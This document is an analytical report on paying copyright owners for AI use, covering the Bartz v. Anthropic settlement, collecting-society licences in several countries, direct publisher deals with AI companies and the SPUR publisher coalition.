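Judge Alsup wrote in his opinion that the claim form mandates no split between author and publisher, and that the default equal split applies only if both choose it. Writer Beware therefore overstates the rule when it says the settlement requires an equal split while a publishing contract is in force. An author whose contract promises 70% of any damages can claim 70%. Textbooks have no default split because their contracts vary too much. If owners cannot agree, a court-appointed special master decides,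 and neither side can appeal.

Alsup defended the default of an even split because most publishing contracts would probably require one anyway. Many authors still resent it. Writer Beware estimates that Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million. Only authors served as class representatives, and Alsup recognised that the absence of publishers might become a problem. Authors and publishers wanted much the same thing from Anthropic, and leaving the division of the money to existing contracts meant that the representatives didn't have to bargain over it, but it also leaves an author with a bad contract no better off.

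Some publishers claimed the whole payment for books when authors were owed a share. In September 2026 the Authors Guild reported that certain publishers had done so by mistake and were correcting their claims. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) relays the Guild's possible explanation for claims on books whose rights had reverted to their authors. A wrong claim can delay an author's payment because, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, works still in dispute must wait for a later round.

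The owners of each undisputed work were to share a first instalment of $2,203.56, about 70% of the full payment. Anthropic was paying into the fund in stages, with the last $450 million due by September 2027. The Authors Guild reports that Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 brought that deadline forward, because the company must finish paying within 30 days of going public.

### The books left off the list

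Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, and the list covers only a fraction of them, even allowing for duplicates. The settlement excludes books without an ISBN or ASIN, and books whose owners never registered them in the United States or registered them too late. These rules exclude many foreign books, whose publishers often had no reason to register there. Eight Italian publishers objected and asked for wider coverage, but the court refused.

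Some authors lost payments because their publishers failed to register their books. The Authors Guild says these authors may have a claim against the publisher if their contract required it to register the book. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for payments they lost this way.

The owners of all these books keep their claims against Anthropic. Legally, that is better than being bound by a deal that pays them nothing. But without timely registration they cannot get statutory damages, so they would normally have to prove what they lost or what Anthropic gained from the copying. If a court valued one pirated copy at the price of a $15 e-book, hardly anyone would sue. The settlement respects outsiders' rights, as the third test of legitimacy requires, but it gives them no practical way to be paid.

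### Appeals and the owners who opted out

Two groups of lawyers appealed in August 2026. The first was Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, the firms that publishers had brought in, according to Cader's *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (2026). They had received none of the fee award because the court had never appointed them to represent the class. The second was another firm that the court had declined to pay. *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that both appeals challenge only the fees.

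Under the settlement agreement, a dispute over fees alone does not delay payments to the class, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026) explains. A third appeal could have been more disruptive. It came from a class member who objected to the payment, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books, but who filed it on 31 August, 12 days after the deadline.

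PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that the parties agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect, assuming the courts did not allow a late appeal to proceed. The parties later told the court they expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).

Copyright owners who opted out of the settlement are still pursuing Anthropic, and they may win more than the class did or nothing. Writer Beware describes a group of joined lawsuits by about 100 authors and publishers, including Esquivel and Castells. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and the authors in one opt-out case chose private mediation, to take place by 14 June 2027.

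## Can collecting societies license AI training?

Anthropic's settlement with authors gave it no permission for future training. Collecting societies in several countries now offer to sell that permission to AI developers. They have had more success selling narrower permissions, such as the right to paste an article into a chatbot at work.

A society can license only the rights it has authority over. That authority can come from owners who sign up, from an extended collective licence or from a statutory licence.

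| Source of authority | Whom the licence binds | How an owner refuses | Who sets the fee | AI uses covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' own mandates | Owners who opted in | By not joining | The society and its customers | From workplace prompts to training |
| Extension by statute (Denmark) | Members, plus non-members who have not opted out | By opting out | The society and its customers | Internal AI tools in schools and workplaces |
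| Statutory licence (Australia) | Every owner whose work the statute covers | The owner cannot refuse | The two sides, or a tribunal if they disagree | Probably prompts for teaching and government work |

### Britain and the United States start with office workers

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells British organisations licences to copy text and images from books, journals and magazines. In April 2025 it announced a licence for generative AI, which it planned to launch in the third quarter of that year. The licence would cover training, fine-tuning (further training an existing model on selected material) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The CLA designed it particularly for authors and publishers who cannot negotiate direct deals.

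Progress has been slow. The CLA's partner Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) was still consulting publishers in June 2025, according to ALPSP's *CLA generative AI training licensing* (2025). *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that publishers could opt in only from March 2026. The CLA had built an online store of content that AI companies could pay to use, and had begun early talks with some of them. The CLA's *AI solution* page offers customers an indemnity, which normally means the seller covers the cost if someone sues over the licensed material. The page does not give a price. In autumn 2026 PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* still called collective licensing "a possible route" and mentioned no customers.

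The CLA has already earned money from a simpler AI licence. Since May 2025 its business and public sector licences have let staff copy works into prompts for AI tools, and publishers received their first payment in March 2026, according to ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026). The CLA can audit a customer's compliance up to twice a year, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. In July 2026 PLS proposed similar permissions for schools and universities, which would also exclude training, and asked whether publishers should take part by default. Under that default, a publisher that ignored the consultation could have its books included, and the licence would work more like an opt-out scheme.

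The American Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) also began with its existing business customers. On 1 July 2024 it added internal AI use to its annual licence, according to Publishers Weekly's *CCC Launches Collective Licensing for AI*. This includes some training, so a drug company could, for example, train a tool on journal articles for its own researchers, but could not sell it. The CCC later created a separate AI Systems Training License for companies that build AI for others. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes this licence as voluntary and non-exclusive. By March 2026 the CCC offered four kinds of AI licence, according to Data Licenses' *CCC AI Licensing Suite*.

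Workplace licences are probably easier to sell than licences for AI developers, because workplaces already pay the society for copying and the society can add AI use at the next renewal. An AI developer is a new customer and may believe that fair use lets it train without paying.

### Yahoo buys a licence for search answers

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit society for web publishers, launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 members and Yahoo as its first commercial licensee, according to Schwartz (2026) in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*. Under its earlier name, the RSL Collective, it let publishers join for free and cited ASCAP and BMI as its models (*Collective Representation for the Internet*). Digiday reported that it wanted to sign up large numbers of publishers before approaching AI companies.

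Yahoo's licence is for Scout, an AI search engine. Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, but the ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds would not say how much (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Guaglione also reports an estimate by the analytics firm Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model, and it can't be checked against Yahoo's fee because the fee is undisclosed.

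The ILC divides the money according to how Scout uses each publisher's content and whether it credits the publisher. Deck (2026), in a post about Guaglione's article, quotes an example in which content used only to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results that Scout displays and credits to the Associated Press.

Suppose a month's fee leaves $10,000 for three publishers. Scout used the first publisher's article to check a date and gave no credit, which earns that publisher one point. It summarised the second's article without naming the source, which earns three points, and displayed and credited a table from the third, which earns six. With ten points in total, each is worth $1,000, so the publishers receive $1,000, $3,000 and $6,000. The ILC's real weights may be quite different.

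A rule like this is practical because a search tool can record what it retrieved. Its treatment of credit is more questionable. If credit raises a publisher's payment, as the example suggests, a publisher that gets no credit misses both the higher payment and the readers who would have followed a link to its site. But under a blanket fee, Yahoo does not save money by hiding its sources, as it would if it paid extra for each credit.

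### What music societies charge for training

Music societies have gone further towards licensing training itself. The German society GEMA asks for 30% of the net income from a generative AI system, including subscription fees, according to its *Two components*. It also requires a minimum royalty if the system earns little or nothing. A song generator with €10 million in annual net income would owe €3 million. GEMA argues in *AI and music* that a lump sum for training would not be nearly enough, given how much the resulting service might earn.

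The 30% is GEMA's asking price. The society has also sued developers, and Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) describes its case about AI memorisation of song lyrics as a deliberate test case to encourage licensing talks. A Munich court ruled for GEMA in that case, against OpenAI, in November 2025. In July 2026 the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs, as *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports. Neither ruling is final. If they survive appeal, developers will have a much stronger reason to negotiate in Germany than in a country where they may not have to pay for training.

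The Swedish society STIM launched a licence for AI training in September 2025, and the first company to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm startup that lets fans make covers and AI-generated songs, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. STIM treats the deal as a pilot. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* explains that members must opt in and that the fee depends partly on how many works the developer uses and the size of its business.

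STIM's *License for AI services* lets a developer train one version of a model and requires a new licence to retrain it. Users may put the songs they generate on streaming services, but large advertising campaigns, films and television need separate agreements. STIM normally licenses only compositions, so a developer would also have to pay record companies for recordings, though the first version of the licence includes some recordings. GEMA also represents songwriters and music publishers, so the developer of a song generator might still have to pay for recordings after paying GEMA 30%.

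### Dividing the money without usage data

Training leaves no record comparable to ASCAP's counts of radio plays. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* explains that training blends individual contributions from the source material into model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

STIM therefore divides its money in two ways. It shares the training fee equally among all the works in the licence. If €100,000 were available for 20,000 songs, each would earn €5, however popular it was. This method is easy to check, but it favours people who register many minor works. Societies that license text would face a similar choice. Equal shares would give a poem as much as a medical encyclopedia, while payment by the word would reward writers for padding their texts.

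When users generate songs, STIM wants to pay for each training song according to its influence on them. The developer must estimate this influence for each new song, using a tool from an approved company such as the startup Sureel. If €10,000 were available for a month's output and the tool traced 0.2% of that output to one training song, STIM would pay €20 for that song. If the estimates prove unreliable, STIM will divide the money according to how the developer used the works in training.

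CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, says that this makes revenues "auditable in real time". STIM calls the technology "relatively new and untested", and its caution seems wise. An auditor could confirm that STIM paid in line with Sureel's percentages, but not that the percentages are right, because nobody knows the true ones. Sureel's tool also has to be part of training, so STIM cannot use it to collect from Suno or Udio, which trained their models without it.

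When there is no data, somebody has to choose a rule for dividing the money. The distribution rules of the British writers' society ALCS (2026) let its board decide on a "clear and equitable basis" for money from certain overseas schemes that make accessible copies of books. The board can choose sensibly, but it would be deciding whether novelists should subsidise poets, and either group could reasonably object.

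### The gaps in an opt-in catalogue

An opt-in society represents only the owners who know about it and have taken the time to join. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a two-part legal analysis from 2026, argues that this leaves the society's catalogue too incomplete to give developers legal certainty. Societies also have weak bargaining power because a large developer can negotiate directly with the biggest publishers. In a 2025 questionnaire, EU governments reported that licensing by societies for AI training "remains rare in the EU".

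Tom West, who runs PLS, answered the point about bargaining power in an interview with Tobitt. West thinks developers will need licences as more websites block their crawlers and more owners sue. He says developers also need writing by people, because the web is "gradually filling up with crap". On this view, a society can offer specialist material that a developer would struggle to collect from many small publishers. When AI companies complain that getting permission is too difficult, West replies that societies have 40 years' experience of doing it.

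Writers seem willing to take part. About 81% of the 13,574 ALCS members surveyed said they would welcome a collective licence for AI, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. Yet 77% did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI, and writers who don't belong to a collecting society may well know less.

How much the gaps in a society's catalogue matter depends on the product. A company building a tool for vets can make good use of a few hundred veterinary books, even if the society has no novels. A developer that wants to train on most of the public web would get some good material from the same catalogue, but licensing it would remove only a small part of the developer's legal risk.

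### Denmark's double opt-out

Denmark has tried to fill such gaps by statute. On 8 December 2025, its Ministry of Culture approved the country's first extended collective licence to cover AI, offered by the society Tekst & Node (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). The licence covers literary works in AI tools for internal use. Primary schools can use it for teaching, educational institutions for administration, and companies and other organisations for tools that only their own people use. It does not let companies such as OpenAI train general models for the public.

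Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive sets the main conditions for such a licence. It must cover a field in which asking each owner for permission would be "typically onerous and impractical". The society must already represent enough owners of the relevant kind of work, treat non-members equally and publicise the licence. Any owner must be able to opt out easily at any time.

The Danish scheme is unusual because owners may have to opt out twice. If a novelist does nothing, the EU's text and data mining exception allows anyone with lawful access to mine her book for free. If she opts out of that exception, people need permission, and the extended licence gives it to Tekst & Node's customers in return for a fee. She is entitled to a share of that fee even if she never joined the society. To keep her book out of those customers' AI tools, she has to opt out of the extended licence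 as well.

Many Danish owners have taken the first step by opting out of the exception. Foged reports that the music society Koda and the publishers' association advised their members to do so, and that the public broadcaster DR and the newspaper group JP/Politikens Hus have opted out.

The scheme probably does less for unclaimed works than it seems to. An owner who has never heard of Tekst & Node is unlikely to have opted out of the exception, so anyone with lawful access can already mine the work for free. The extension mainly affects owners who have objected to free mining but have not joined the society. Foged assumes that it also covers uses partly outside the exception, and for those uses it could affect owners who have neither opted out nor joined.

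Like the CLA and the CCC, Tekst & Node is selling AI rights to existing customers, offering them as supplements to its agreements for primary schools and workplaces. Foged calls the approval the beginning of commercialising copyright in relation to AI, so there is little evidence yet of what customers will pay or how much of the money will reach non-members.

### Are customers paying for what is already free?

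In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, asks whether Nordic societies are selling customers permission for uses that the law already allows. As Still accepts, nobody is sure how far the text and data mining exceptions cover generative AI. But it seems clear that a company needs permission to include protected works in an AI tool's output, and does not need it for a use that clearly falls within an exception.

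Suppose a school pays €1,000 for a licence to mine 1,000 books, and the owners of 600 have never opted out of the exception. If the school has lawful access to the books and the licence covers only mining, €600 of the fee pays for permission the school doesn't need. The school may still pay it to avoid checking every title.

Still examines whether charging for such uses complies with the EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management. The directive requires collecting societies to negotiate with customers in good faith and base their fees partly on the economic value of the rights. They must also publish yearly reports on the money they collect and pay out, and let their members decide the general policy for dividing it. Owners must consent specifically to each type of right that a society manages for them, so an old mandate for photocopying does not automatically include AI.

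These rules give members some control over problems like the missing usage data, but they do not cover how a society should set a fee when the law is unclear. Tekst & Node could reply to Still that many Danish owners have opted out of the exception and that its licence covers uses the exception does not. This defence would be more convincing if the society charged only for those works and uses.

### Why a national licence is a poor fit for a global model

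Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* considers extended licences potentially the best compromise, but finds serious problems with using them for training general models. Its second part points out that an extended licence under Article 12 works only in the country that created it. That suits a Danish primary school, whose copying happens in Denmark, but a developer training on books from across the EU would need a separate licence in each country that offered one.

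The 2014 directive encourages societies to license online music across several countries, but the European Commission reported in 2021, and the German justice ministry in 2025, that societies had not made full use of the system. This may limit its value as a precedent for AI licensing.

A licence that covers only copying for training also does not protect the developer if the model later reproduces a work. GEMA's case against OpenAI concerned such reproduction of memorised text. The society could license outputs too, but Wolters Kluwer warns that extending these licences to non-members could interfere disproportionately with their rights. A novelist, for example, might accept a model learning from her book but object strongly to it reproducing a chapter.

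Opting out later is also difficult. Spain's withdrawn decree would have required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of the owner's opt-out. It did not explain how a developer could do this with a finished model. Removing one book's influence is very hard without retraining the model. A developer might also pay again for a book it had already licensed directly.

Wolters Kluwer's preferred solution is better software for voluntary licensing. Online advertising systems already process billions of tiny transactions a day, and a similar system could show a developer who owns a work, what it costs and how to pay. This would reduce the time and money spent on bargaining, especially for works that a tool looks up repeatedly. But the system could not license works whose owners never entered a price, so its coverage would have much the same gaps as an opt-in society's.

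### Australia's schools and governments already have a licence

In Australia, a collecting society can cover every owner's work without asking for mandates. Under the Copyright Act 1968, schools and universities may copy and share text and images for educational purposes if they pay a collecting society, the Copyright Agency. Federal and state governments may also use copyright material for government services if they pay. Owners cannot refuse either use, and the Copyright Tribunal can set the price if the two sides do not agree.

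The education licence depends more on the purpose of the copying than on the technology. A teacher who puts a chapter into an AI tool to write quiz questions is therefore probably covered, though the Act does not allow copying on a scale that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A company that copied the same chapter to train a commercial chatbot could not rely on the school's licence, because its purpose would not be solely educational.

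The Copyright Agency has to proceed differently with businesses, because its licence for them depends on members' mandates. In May 2025 it extended that licence so that staff could put news content into AI prompts, and it planned to add other material later (Copyright Agency, 2026). In March 2026 it began consulting members about licensing RAG, fine-tuning and training within businesses and by AI developers.

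Parliament could in theory avoid all this by widening the statutory licences to cover general AI training, but it would have to consider the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The test allows exceptions only in certain special cases, and the exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. India's proposed compulsory licence would have to meet the same test.

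Wolters Kluwer doubts that a statutory licence for general training could pass the test and still be useful. A narrow licence might pass but leave developers with too much legal risk, while one broad enough to protect them might not count as a "special case". Authors dislike tiny payments per book, but these may make the second step easier to satisfy, because the training income from any single book is probably too small to matter to its normal sales.

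The number of works involved would not necessarily rule out such a licence either, since exceptions for private copying affect huge numbers of works and have survived. How precisely the law defines the use matters more, so a licence for schools to train models for their own pupils would be easier to defend than one for any developer to train any model.

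## What direct AI licensing deals pay and disclose

The largest publishers can get paid without a collecting society or a statutory licence, because AI companies negotiate with them directly. Trackers rely on what the parties announce and what journalists find out, so nobody knows exactly how many of these deals exist. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public relations news site, listed more than 40 in late November. But The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a log by Rob Kelly that had reached 99 two months earlier.

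### Why training, retrieval and display have different prices

An AI company may want permission to train a model on a publisher's archive, look up its articles when users ask questions, or show users summaries and extracts, usually with links. Contracts often bundle these permissions, but each has a different value.

A flat fee suits training because a developer can copy an archive once. No single newspaper is essential to a model that learns from billions of other documents. The developer may also believe that fair use already allows the training, or may have copied the articles years ago. A publisher therefore gets a good price for training mainly when its archive is behind a paywall or the publisher looks likely to sue.

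Publishers can charge repeatedly for retrieval more easily than for training. If a model finished training in March, its training data won't include the result of a November election, so its developer needs new reporting every day. The publisher can charge for a year's access or for each use, and can cut off a buyer that stops paying.

Publishers that are paid to have their work displayed in AI answers can still lose readers. A link may bring some in, but many people will read the answer and go no further. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, only a third of users said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) cites the institute's finding that referrals from Google had fallen by 33%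 worldwide.

Suppose a magazine earns two cents from each visit and AI answers reduce its visits by 30 million a year. It loses $600,000, which a display fee of $500,000 would not cover. Whether it should still sign depends on what happens if it refuses. If the AI company would summarise the articles anyway, $500,000 is better than nothing. If refusing would keep the articles out of the answers and bring the readers back, the magazine would do better to refuse.

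Some buyers share revenue instead of paying a fee. ProRata, which makes an AI search tool for publishers' own websites, gives publishers half of the advertising income from each answer. If an answer earned $1 and 60% of the answer came from one publisher, that publisher would get 30 cents. The Reuters Institute reported in May 2026 that ProRata had agreements with more than 200 partners, but it is a much smaller business than OpenAI or Google.

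AI licensing deals seem to be moving away from training on publishers' content. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* found that deals in 2025 typically allowed training, but Kelly thinks it is becoming less common in newer deals. Pachal (2026) writes in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the big agreements appear to be slowing and that buyers are starting to pay when a publisher's content appears in an answer.

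Pachal argues that this leaves out the value of the sources an assistant can search but doesn't quote. If it can search ten newspapers but quotes one, the other nine earn nothing, even though having them available made the answer more reliable. A small access fee on top of a payment per use would compensate them.

The trend has exceptions. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) said in June that Google wanted wider permissions from publishers, including for training. The big companies also choose partners differently. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signed a handful more. Amazon and Microsoft were trying marketplaces.

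### Reported fees and confirmed terms

News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* of London and many Australian newspapers, made the best-known early deal in May 2024. OpenAI announced in *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) that it could show News Corp's journalism in answers and use it "to enhance its products", a phrase broad enough to include training. The deal covers current and archived articles but not content from News Corp's other businesses, such as the books of its publisher HarperCollins.

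The announcement gave no price. Everything-PR repeats the widely reported figure of more than $250 million over five years, but warns that for most deals on its list, at least one party has not confirmed the terms.

Meta has been the most active buyer since late 2025. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports that Meta signed seven multi-year deals in December 2025 with publishers including CNN, Fox News, USA Today and the magazine group People Inc. An executive at People Inc. described its agreement as "all-you-can-eat", with a flat fee for access. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta would pay the newspaper's parent company, News Corp, up to $50 million a year for three years. News Corp could receive much less if part of the fee depends on usage or targets.

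The price of the Condé Nast deal has not leaked. The deal itself became public after the magazine group's chief executive, who has since left, mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people and two people familiar with the matter told Davies.

Apple offered more than 20 news organisations partnerships for its Siri AI assistant but did not disclose the financial terms, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

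| Deal | Date and length | Fee | Use covered | Confirmed by a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024, reportedly five years | Reportedly over $250 million in total | Display in answers and product improvement | The deal and its uses |
| People Inc. and Meta | December 2025, multi-year | Undisclosed flat fee | Content for Meta's AI models | The flat fee and multi-year term |
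| News Corp and Meta | March 2026, reportedly three years | Reportedly up to $50 million a year | Content for Meta's AI products | The deal |
| Apple and more than 20 news organisations | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Journalism in Siri AI | No financial terms |

*Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a trade press report that OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Each is a tenth or less of what News Corp reportedly gets from OpenAI. The gap might reflect the size of the markets, the uses covered or how likely each publisher was to sue, but nobody outside the deals can tell which.

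Company accounts may not show how much AI deals pay. In its August 2026 results, News Corp (2026) confirmed its relationships with OpenAI and Meta and said that content licensing revenue had risen, but gave no separate figure for AI. If both deals paid the reported maximum, they would bring in about $100 million a year, or 1.1% of News Corp's $9.03 billion in revenue. Their share of profit could be larger, because existing articles cost little to license. If the whole $100 million were profit, it would equal about 6% of the company's $1.63 billion in segment EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).

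People Inc. said on its third-quarter earnings call that Meta and Apple News had contributed significantly to $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue. Its licensing revenue from Meta that quarter was therefore at most $52.7 million, and could be far lower. USA Today Co. called its AI licensing revenue "notable" in the first quarter without giving an amount, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*.

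### Suing one company and signing with another

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and Perplexity two years later. It signed a deal with Amazon between the two lawsuits, in May 2025. The deal lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its models on the newspaper's content (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). The case against OpenAI had not reached trial by October 2026.

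Lawsuits and licensing deals can support each other. The *Times* can cite its Amazon deal as an example of a company paying for training, which OpenAI says it can do for free. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* refused to count lost training fees as market harm, but other courts may disagree. Even if they do, the Amazon deal would be hard to use as evidence because it covers both display and training, and a court would have to work out how much of the payment was for each.

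A lawsuit also shows other AI companies what refusing to pay might cost. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that unsealed material in the *Times* case could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. A newspaper outside the case might get a better offer because the *Times* paid for the lawyers.

News Corp calls its version of this strategy "woo and sue". It has licensed content to OpenAI and Meta while suing Perplexity and Brave, which it accuses of scraping its articles and selling them to other AI companies. CNN has signed deals with Meta and Google but has sued Perplexity. USA Today Co. signed with Meta and later sued OpenAI. By October 2026 OpenAI had about 20 deals with publishers and faced a similar number of lawsuits.

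Some licensing deals settle lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement, and music companies have made similar settlements with AI song generators. A critic quoted in Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers’ AI licensing deals* thinks even ordinary deals "amount to settling without litigation" and that publishers are selling too cheaply to companies that want to replace them.

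That criticism is strongest when the contract also releases the AI company from claims over past training. The publisher then receives one payment for both the license and the release, and outsiders cannot see how little it may have accepted for either. But a publisher that cannot afford years in court may reasonably prefer the money, and it can still sue AI companies that have not signed a deal with it.

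### What happens when a deal expires

When a contract ends, the AI company loses access to new articles but keeps any model it has already trained on the archive. A publisher could ask for a clause requiring the company to retire such models, but few buyers would agree to discard an expensive product because one supplier left. One question raised in the Digiday article about pros and cons is what leverage a publisher has at renewal if the company has already trained on decades of its work.

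A publisher's best leverage in renewing a deal is probably the reporting it has yet to publish. Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive and daily news together for $3 million a year. After three years the AI company may offer $1 million for the news alone, because it has already learned what it can from the archive. A magazine that tests new laptops every week may get better renewal terms than a publisher whose main asset is a large collection of old articles.

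OpenAI and the British magazine group Future (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that they were renewing their partnership. Future publishes specialist news and lifestyle content, which should keep its value because products and prices change. The renewal is a good sign that OpenAI still wants this material, but we would have to compare the old and new fees to know which side had gained leverage.

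If the reported lengths are right, both of News Corp's big deals will expire in 2029. News Corp could then use each buyer's offer to bargain with the other, or lose two large payments within months of each other.

### Who loses when the terms are secret

Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, told analysts in August 2026 that he could not discuss the details of "confidential AI agreements". Later in the same call, according to a transcript published by VectorShift, he said that OpenAI and Meta had "established benchmarks that other principled companies should follow", although benchmarks are hard to follow when their details are confidential.

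Undisclosed terms most immediately affect publishers negotiating their first deal. Suppose a regional newspaper group is offered $400,000 a year and hears that a similar group got $1 million. The higher fee might include the archive, a release of past claims or a promise not to license anyone else. Without those details, the newspaper group cannot tell whether its offer is low, but the AI company can because it knows what it has paid other publishers.

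Writers may be unable to check their share. Suppose a freelance contributor's contract gives her half of any licensing income from her articles, and her magazine licenses 300,000 articles for $6 million. If the magazine divides the fee equally among the articles, she should get $10 of the $20 for each of hers. If it sends her $2 per article, she needs to know the total fee and how the magazine divided it before she can object. The magazine might say that most of the money was for technical access, so she has no claim to it. Many staff journalists have no contractual right to a share, but they may also want to know the total when they negotiate their pay.

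García's concern about secret music deals applies here too, since courts and legislatures cannot see what buyers pay. Public lists show only that deals exist. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists many licences as evidence of "robust and expanding" markets, but the list would be much more persuasive if it included the amounts paid. The tracker that the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) describes also relies on public information. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the parties to produce their contracts but may let them keep the prices from the public, so the next publisher to negotiate a deal does not learn them.

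Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues for intervening now because the prices and deal structures that companies establish today will be hard to change later. News Corp's reported fees give this some support. Its OpenAI deal averages about $50 million a year, which is also the reported annual maximum for its Meta deal two years later. The match could be a coincidence, or the first price could have become the starting point for the second.

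The parties have understandable reasons for confidentiality. An AI company that has paid one group $50 million does not want the next to start by asking for the same, and a publisher that accepted a low price does not want its next buyer to know. Contracts may also reveal products still in development, and each side may fear that an opponent in court will use the price against it.

A better argument for secrecy is that publishing prices could help the buyers coordinate. If Google and Meta could see each other's fees, they might find it easier to keep their offers low without discussing them. This is a good reason not to publish every current contract, but a much weaker reason to hide the total from writers who are owed part of it, or from a regulator that could publish averages a year later.

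### SPUR and a common record of use

Publishers have started to work together on some of these problems. In February 2026 the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including *The New York Times*. In November the owner of the *Daily Mail* joined the board of the coalition, which has been nicknamed the "NATO of news" (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*).

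SPUR requires less solidarity than its nickname suggests. Its *Frequently asked questions* says that it is not a collective licensing organisation and that members keep "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". Unlike the Internet Licensing Collective, which sells Yahoo a blanket licence, SPUR sells nothing. It recommends technical standards and good practice for publishers to use in their own negotiations.

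Its main product so far is a standard for reporting how AI systems use journalism. SPUR released a draft for comment in June, according to Tobitt (2026) in *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content*. It launched the standard in October. Granger (2026), in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*, says the standard is meant to show publishers when an AI company retrieves an article, cites it or uses it as evidence.

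Suppose someone asks an AI assistant why trains are not running. The assistant retrieves four articles, relies on two of them and cites one. The publisher of the article it relied on but did not cite may now never learn that the article contributed to the answer. Under a common standard, the AI company would report retrievals, reliance and citations to every publisher in the same format. A newspaper might then find that an assistant had retrieved its articles a million times in a month, relied on them 300,000 times and cited them 40,000 times. It could charge for each use, or check whether its flat fee still made sense.

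Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* says publishers want the framework to lead to usage-based licences. The framework would therefore help most with retrieval, since training leaves no comparable record of use.

AI companies also have to agree to report their uses of content, because a standard cannot count uses that nobody reports. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that SPUR has invited technology companies to join an advisory board. These companies have a reason to hesitate, because better records may lead to bigger bills. The same article quotes Alex Springer as saying that developers can use free credits from services such as Exa or Parallel to get publishers' content quickly, while negotiating a licence takes much longer.

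This helps explain why publishers are also suing the middlemen. News Corp has warned Brave's customers that they may be buying stolen goods. Separately, a judge allowed Reddit's lawsuit to continue after finding it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to get Reddit's material through third-party scrapers. If such cases succeed, licensing may become the easier way to get the content.

### Where antitrust law limits joint bargaining

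David Buttle, a consultant who works on SPUR, told the Reuters Institute that news publishers are fragmented while the buyers are "a handful of players with endless resources". Newspapers compete with one another, and antitrust law normally prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, which makes the obvious response, bargaining together, legally difficult.

The law usually lets publishers cooperate on other matters, such as a format for reporting retrievals, because each remains free to charge what it likes. They would run a serious legal risk if they agreed to accept no less than one cent per retrieval, or to refuse to deal with Google until it raised its offer. A "recommended" price could carry the same risk if members treated it as a minimum. SPUR insists on its members' autonomy, which probably reduces its legal risk but also lets any member accept a poor offer and weaken the others'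 position.

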